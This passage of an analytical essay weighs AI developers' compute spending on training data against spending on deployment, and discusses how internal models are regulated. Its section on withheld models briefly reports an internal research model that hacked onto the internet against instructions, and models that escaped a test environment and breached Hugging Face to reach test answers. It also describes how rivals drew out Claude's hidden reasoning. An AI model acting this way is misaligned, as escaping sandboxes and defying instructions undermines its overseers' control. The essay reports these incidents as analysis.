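Ord leaves out constant factors, but the threefold cost of training on a token matters here. With it, the present model costs 3*ND* + *dNI*, ignoring post-training. Developers who want to minimise training compute split a tenfold increase in pre-training evenly between weights and data, which multiplies each by √10, or about 3.2. Answers then cost 3.2 times as much as well, because every token has to pass through the extra weights. The larger model costs

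30*ND* + 3.2*dNI*,

while letting the present model write *k* times as much costs

3*ND* + *kdNI*.

The two are equal when

*d* = 27*D* / ((*k* − 3.2)*I*).

Here *k* is the amount of extra thinking that helps as much as ten times the pre-training. Ord's estimates put it between 10 and 100, and his rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, gives about 27. With his round figures of 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, the break-even points are:

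| Extra thinking that matches ten times the pre-training | Questions at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 10 times | about 40 billion |
| 27 times | about 11 billion |
| 100 times | about 2.8 billion |

These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend on answer length, which matters for agents. If each task takes 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the middle figure falls from 11 billion questions to about 110 million tasks. The developer may also have no choice if extra inference stops helping first.

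Distillation can pay off much sooner, because it teaches the model one ability without making it larger. *N* is then the same before and after, so it cancels out and the developer only has to count tokens. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem if it writes 20,000 tokens. The developer collects 100,000 such problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times, which takes 32 billion tokens. It keeps a quarter of them, and training on those 8 billion costs as much as generating 24 billion. If the trained model needs only 4,000 tokens per problem, each use saves 16,000, and the developer recovers its costs after

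(32 billion + 24 billion) / 16,000 = 3.5 million uses.

The saving isn't guaranteed, since DeepSeek's small distilled models still reasoned at length. If a model needs as many tokens after training as before, it saves no tokens to offset the computing power already used.

On these assumptions, training an ability into a model is worthwhile only if many people will use it. Ord points out that a developer with a single question to answer could let the model write trillions of tokens without changing the total budget much. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 10 trillion in Ord's example, and the proof is needed only once. But if millions of customers ask an agent to repair the same kind of fault, the developer has a reason to make training data about it. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a developer has to choose between running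 agents and making training data.

### Anthropic's accounts

Ord wrote in February 2025 that serving users apparently took more compute than training did for most commercial models. The best public evidence since then is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on October 26 before a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the main figures and adds estimates of its own:

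| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free use of Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

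Paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The share for paying and free users together fell from about 49% to about 34%. Anthropic's half-yearly bill grew by $6.6 billion over that year, and about 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use.

Anthropic used its chips mainly for its own development work, but its revenue came from customers paying for Claude's output, not its research. That revenue was almost twice the entire compute bill. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. This favours the view that sales pay for more chips than they use, rather than taking chips away from training.

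An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports, fits the trend. It put Anthropic's spending for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, so about 40% went to serving customers. Epoch called these figures somewhat speculative, but their total is close to the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later reported, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi. Epoch's figures for two smaller Chinese developers, drawn from the companies' accounts, give serving shares of 21% at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai for parts of 2025.

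The pattern may have changed since June. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 as $18.8 billion, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than for the whole first half. About half of the third-quarter spending was for capacity rented at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has already ordered, so serving customers may have taken a larger share than before.

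Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $1.72 per dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. Part of the fall is because short-term capacity costs significantly more than the same chips under a long contract. If Anthropic paid double for short-term capacity, the half of the budget spent on it would have bought only a third of the computing power. Shares of spending can therefore differ a good deal from shares of chips.

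### Most research spending is not the final training run

Ord's formula follows one model through its life, so it leaves out failed experiments and models that a developer never releases. These turn out to be expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute went on training the models they released:

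| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from documents they published before selling shares. Denain and Wu worked out the cost of the final runs from the arithmetic each model required:

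cost = operations / (peak speed of a chip × fraction of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second but achieve a quarter of that. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

These figures are highly uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's total is for a video generator. Excluding it lowers the share to roughly 12%, which Denain and Wu say is an underestimate because they could not also exclude the generator's research costs. OpenAI's figures date from when the company was much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

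These estimates help reconcile Ord's remark with Anthropic's accounts. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of Anthropic's R&D compute, as they did at these three companies, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026, less than the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving paying customers. Ord could therefore be right that a successful model uses more compute in deployment than in its own training, even though Anthropic spent two and a half times as much on R&D as on serving those customers.

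### How much of it makes training data?

Gwern's claim about computing power concerns only the part of R&D that generates rollouts and synthetic data. Denain and Wu write that OpenAI's other $4.5 billion in spending included synthetic data, scaling experiments and basic research, but they give no separate figure for synthetic data. Their categories also split the computing power that Gwern describes. They count post-training as part of the final run, so that category includes the rollouts from a released model's reinforcement learning, while synthetic data written beforehand is counted in the $4.5 billion.

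For data generation to account for the whole $4.5 billion, about nine times the cost of the final runs, OpenAI would have had to generate roughly 27 tokens for every token in those runs. This estimate assumes that the models generating the data were the same size as the models being trained, and it counts only arithmetic.

However, chips tend to run less efficiently during inference, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower fraction of peak speed for reinforcement learning. If chips achieved 24% of their peak in training and 8% in generation, a token would take as much chip time to generate as to train on. OpenAI would then have needed to generate only nine tokens for each one in the final runs to account for the full $4.5 billion. A developer that discards most attempts at hard problems could reach that ratio for reinforcement learning. But the ratio seems far too high for 2024, when most training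 text still came from people, and it leaves nothing for experiments. Data generation therefore probably accounted for well under $4.5 billion, but the calculation can't show whether it was a tenth of that amount or half.

Anthropic's R&D spending is a broader category still, because it includes internal use of Claude. It covers both an engineer's agent fixing a program and a rollout in a sandbox. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving.

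Two invented companies show how little the published totals reveal:

| Use of compute | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, paying and free | 34% | 34% |
| Generating rollouts and synthetic data | 40% | 8% |
| Updating weights in final training runs | 8% | 8% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 12% | 30% |
| Employees' agents | 6% | 20% |

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, would both report that 34% of their compute went to customers and 66% to R&D, a split much like Anthropic's. But company A uses its models mainly to make training data, while company B spends 54% of its compute on agents and other work for customers and staff.

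Some of the work that counts as serving also produces training data for other companies. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic would presumably record the cost of generating those answers as serving, and MiniMax's R&D compute would not include the computing power used to run Claude.

### Chips that customers could not get

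Even a perfect breakdown would show how a developer divided up too few chips. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. With more chips, Anthropic would have served more customers, and the share of compute used to serve them might have been well above 27%.

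Anthropic could have served more customers with the chips it had by doing less research. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7 of revenue. At that rate, moving $100 million of compute from research to serving customers would have brought in nearly $700 million more. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company will not let its compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this makes it harder to serve customers.

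This is some of the best evidence that a leading developer values building the next model more than immediate sales. It is weaker evidence about training data, because Rao's minimum covers experiments and pre-training as well as rollouts. The $7 is also an average, and the next customer might bring in less. Some research may not reduce Anthropic's sales. For example, if customers use Claude mostly during working hours, the company can generate rollouts at night on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

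Anthropic may also expect the research to pay off in later sales. Its current R&D is for models that customers will use next year, when there should be more customers. If serving costs grow 2.3-fold again, they will reach about $5.5 billion in the first half of 2027, nearly as much as the $5.93 billion spent on R&D a year earlier. When a company is growing this fast, comparing R&D with serving costs from the same half-year makes research look larger relative to the sales it leads to.

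thezvi reads the prospectus differently, as a plan for "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. On that reading, the present generation of Claude matters mostly for what it contributes to the next. But agents that run experiments could close the loop as well as training data could, so the plan fits either view of what reasoning models are for.

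### Compute on other companies' books

Many customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Epoch AI estimated that including the compute behind such services would have raised Anthropic's total by roughly 25% at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's accounts leave this compute out and the same percentage held in early 2026, it would add about $2.2 billion, all of it for serving. The share of the total spent on serving paying customers would rise from 27% to 41%, and including free users would bring it to 47%. The estimate is tentative, and the prospectus may treat some of these costs differently.

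Deployment could take a larger share of computing power across the industry than at the companies that build the best models, because other companies also run models they did not train. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It suggests that some of the rest runs openly available models, whose users pay for inference but usually do no large-scale training.

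### The figures that would decide it

Comparing the two uses by computing power would require a developer to publish its chip-hours for each kind of work, including inference that cloud partners run on its behalf. The most important figure would be the chip-hours spent generating rollouts and synthetic data that went into training a released model. If these exceeded the chip-hours for customers and employees' agents combined, Gwern would be right about computing power, at least for that developer. If they came to only a few per cent, it would be hard to call training data the main use by this measure.

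The developer would also have to state how it classified work that served both purposes. For example, an employee's agent may repair a program, and the company may later train on the transcript. No customer contract prevents this, since the company owns both the code and the transcript. Counting the session only as agent work would leave out its use as training data, and counting it twice would make the total exceed the computing power available. A separate figure for such sessions would avoid both problems and show how much the two uses overlap.

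Less detailed accounts could still show whether the chip shortage has limited the share of computing power used for serving. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity this year and aims to double that in 2027. If customers have been waiting for chips, the serving share should rise as the new capacity arrives. If it stays near 27% after customers can buy all they want, the shortage does not explain why the share is low.

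## Which models are released, and what outsiders can see

Developers don't disclose their chip-hours, but anyone can see which models they sell. By Gwern's argument, if a large model is worth more as a source of training data than as a product, we should expect its developer to keep it private, train a smaller model on its output and sell the smaller one. Gwern thought Anthropic had already done this and suspected the same of Google, whose Gemini Flash models were fast and very cheap.

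### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's Opus models are larger than its Sonnet models. According to a rumour in late 2024, the company had trained an Opus 3.5, kept it private and used it to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gwern repeated the rumour in January 2025 without giving a source, and applied it to the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which users had nicknamed 3.6.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder took this as a denial of the Opus 3.5 story in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors*, and Willison connected it with rumours that Sonnet was a distilled model.

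Amodei was in a position to know, and his denial is broad. But he also had a reason to make it, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were less remarkable than they looked. He put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, and including a larger teacher model's cost would have raised that figure.

Amodei's denial may not apply to the version of 3.5 Sonnet that Gwern was writing about, which was the October one. Amodei placed Sonnet's training 9 to 12 months before he wrote, in early 2024, and its release 15 months after GPT-4's, in June 2024. Both dates fit the original version. Taken literally, though, the denial covers every model Anthropic sold as 3.5 Sonnet. Gwern offered no evidence, so the denial is more credible than his claim, but it is less conclusive for the October version.

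Anthropic could have had an unreleased Opus without using it to train another model. Amodei wrote that companies sometimes train larger models that aren't ready or that need more than one attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The unusual part of Gwern's prediction is that the developer would keep the teacher model secret.

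### What developers sold and what they kept

Since then, the leading developers have mostly sold their large models. OpenAI sold o1-pro. It also sold o3 and the other models it has named as sources of training text for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at a higher price than Opus 5.5. A developer can evidently sell a model while also using it to train its successor, which weakens the case for keeping the model private. However, OpenAI also mentioned unnamed specialised models that may have written training examples, and some of those may never have been sold.

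In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, then its most capable model for coding and agent work, to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse, particularly for cybercrime, and give defenders time to prepare. Before that, companies had usually restricted access for commercial reasons, for instance by offering advanced models only to paying customers.

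OpenAI kept one research model in-house, and the public heard about it in May 2026 because of its mathematical results. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026), OpenAI later withdrew the model from its own staff because of safety concerns. In one incident, the model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. OpenAI then improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

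In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

Neither company said it held a model back to use it as a teacher, though they may have used these models that way. Outsiders know only about the private models that a company has chosen to mention or that have caused trouble. Internal models aren't always stronger than the ones on sale. Anthropic said the research model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1.

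More often, a company uses a model privately for a while and then releases it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, and they made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before its release. OpenAI did the same with a version of GPT-5.5. The descriptions of the Opus models and GPT-5.5 don't establish how long the private use lasted.

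Even a short delay in release matters when models improve quickly. METR found that the length of tasks that agents could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a company with a six-month lead over the public has agents that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(6/7)). If the doubling time were half as long, the factor would be about 3.3.

### Selling a model also teaches rivals

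Anyone who buys a model's answers can train another model on them. The reasoning is usually the most useful part. A rival that buys the time-zone repair gets two changed lines, but the full transcript would also show how the agent found the fault. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples of a Gemini model's reasoning were enough to make another model much better at competition mathematics.

OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its chain of thought, citing competitive advantage. DeepSeek let users read R1's chain of thought, and Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention. He called showing the chain of thought a user interface choice, but it also affects what competitors can copy.

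Hiding the reasoning protects an agent from rivals less well than it protects a chatbot. An agent working on a customer's computer has to run its commands there, so the customer can record each command and its result. A rival can learn a lot from that record.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

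| Company | Exchanges | Approximate share | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agents' coding and use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents' reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |

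That is about 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could produce. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers.

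Some prompts were attempts to get around hidden reasoning. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A reconstruction may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a developer can still train on it if the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which gave DeepSeek grades for reinforcement learning as well as text to imitate.

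When Anthropic launched a new model during the copying, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Only Anthropic can see all these records, so its count is hard to check. It also used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. DeepSeek seems to have copied relatively little even by Anthropic's own figures, since 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1. But the s1 result shows that a small number of well-chosen examples can help a lot.

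Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, but objects to competitors using it without permission, through false accounts and in breach of its terms. Anthropic now tries to detect prompts that draw out chains of thought. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, because the clear, complete explanations that help customers are also useful for training a rival's model.

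The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. NDTV reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Fable 5 dates from June, so Moonshot would have had less than seven weeks. That is long enough to collect examples for post-training, but probably too short for Fable 5 to account for the whole of a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

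China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary published with the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, US intelligence agencies issued a joint advisory about industrial-scale copying. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, The Next Web reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

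If Anthropic's account is right, its rivals valued Claude's output as training data enough to make a great effort to get it. The risk of copying also gives developers a reason to withhold their best models even when chips aren't scarce. So far, that risk has not stopped Anthropic from selling large models.

### If the extra computing power goes to deployment

The two uses also affect people outside the companies differently. Ord described these effects in the February 2025 essay for Forethought, then revised the account that October. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) softened several of the claims.

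If models improve mainly by using more inference for each customer, a new model would have a smaller immediate effect on the world, because a company that needs 100 times as much inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks with the same chips. The first AI to match people at a job might also cost more than their wages. Selling AI would become less like selling software, where an extra customer costs little.

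Anthropic's accounts do not show that last change. The company spent a much smaller share of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The limit on chip capacity is easier to see, since Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve. Ord's expectation that richer users would get better answers came true early, when OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

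Ord also expected stolen weights to lose value, because a thief who wanted to run the model for many users would still have to pay for the inference. The October version qualified this with "somewhat" and added that a thief might need only a few answers, for example about biological weapons. Such a thief wouldn't need cheap inference at scale, and extra inference makes more models dangerous. The same applies to models with published weights. Anthropic evidently still considers open weights important, since it warned that publishing copied models would spread dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control.

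The copying of Claude suggests another reason guarding the weights may not be enough. A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by buying its answers.

Ord's argument about legal thresholds is easier to put into numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶. With Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with *T* operations and given *k* times the usual inference performs like one trained with

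*T* × *k*^0.7

operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one at the European threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's. It would stay below both thresholds however much inference its users bought.

In practice, the gains may level off before *k* reaches 720, and the most capable models will probably exceed the thresholds anyway. The EU can also classify a model by its capabilities, and its code of practice requires developers to take inference into account. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow regulators to switch from compute to capabilities. Training compute has therefore become a less reliable guide to risk, but lawmakers still use it. California adopted its threshold months after Ord's first essay.

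### If it goes into training

Ord expected outsiders to know less about the best models if developers put the extra inference into training instead. A company could make its leading model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The public would have no chance to try the model and get used to it, so a later release could come as a shock.

Outsiders knew that OpenAI had a strong private research model, but had an incomplete picture of how it behaved. The public learned of its mathematical ability in May. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that the model had posted results to GitHub. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, but redacted much of what METR considered most informative.

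Ord also expected faster progress, especially if repeated amplification and distillation worked for language models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled fits this, but research by agents could also explain it. In October 2025, Ord observed that no developer had yet visibly succeeded with the repeated cycle. He also cited a report that xAI had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to train Grok 4, apparently without a large improvement, so heavy use of inference during training evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress.

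### Rules for models that stay inside

Ord wrote that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places a model on the European market. Lawyers now disagree about whether that leaves out internal models, and Pistillo calls it an open question. One argument for including them is that the AI Act covers systems supplied "for own use in the Union". Another is that the European Commission's guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of one placed on the market.

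In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) interpret the Act as covering most internal models that a company has connected to tools and put to work. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model doesn't qualify. The law firm Weil reads the Act more narrowly, as generally excluding purely internal models unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

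A private teacher model would be a hard case for regulators. No customer uses it, but much of the product's ability may come from the teacher's output, so a regulator could argue that the teacher is essential to the product. Its location might also matter if the company ran it only in the United States.

Even if the Act applies, regulators may learn little about internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that developers must provide detailed reports only on models they place on the market, while for internal ones regulators mainly see a general description of safety procedures. However, a developer that has signed the code of practice must describe how it plans to improve a released model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The EU's AI Office could therefore learn indirectly about a teacher model from the report on its student model.

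The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The office can also block sales, but that power doesn't affect models that aren't for sale. Its first requests for information, in late August, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office also asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data.

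California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define the word. It is unclear whether a teacher model would count as extensively used if it wrote billions of tokens but only a handful of employees used it.

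The summaries are confidential, and Transformer reports that a single adviser in the state's emergency office reviews them. It also reports that companies opposed an earlier draft of the law that would have made the summaries public. The law sets no minimum standard for safety practices, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

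New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect next year, has nearly identical wording on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state, but not to list their internal models. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of whether companies follow their own safety plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends such laws on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a fair argument for starting with disclosure, but it is weaker when the disclosures are secret and nobody checks them.

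No federal law generally requires American developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in their models, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A federal bill on evaluating advanced AI would let the government demand code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know whom to ask, and nothing would alert them to a model that never leaves the company.

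Ord had recommended that companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar proposal, which would require developers to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If those disclosures named the models that wrote training data, officials could learn of a private teacher model before it caused an incident.
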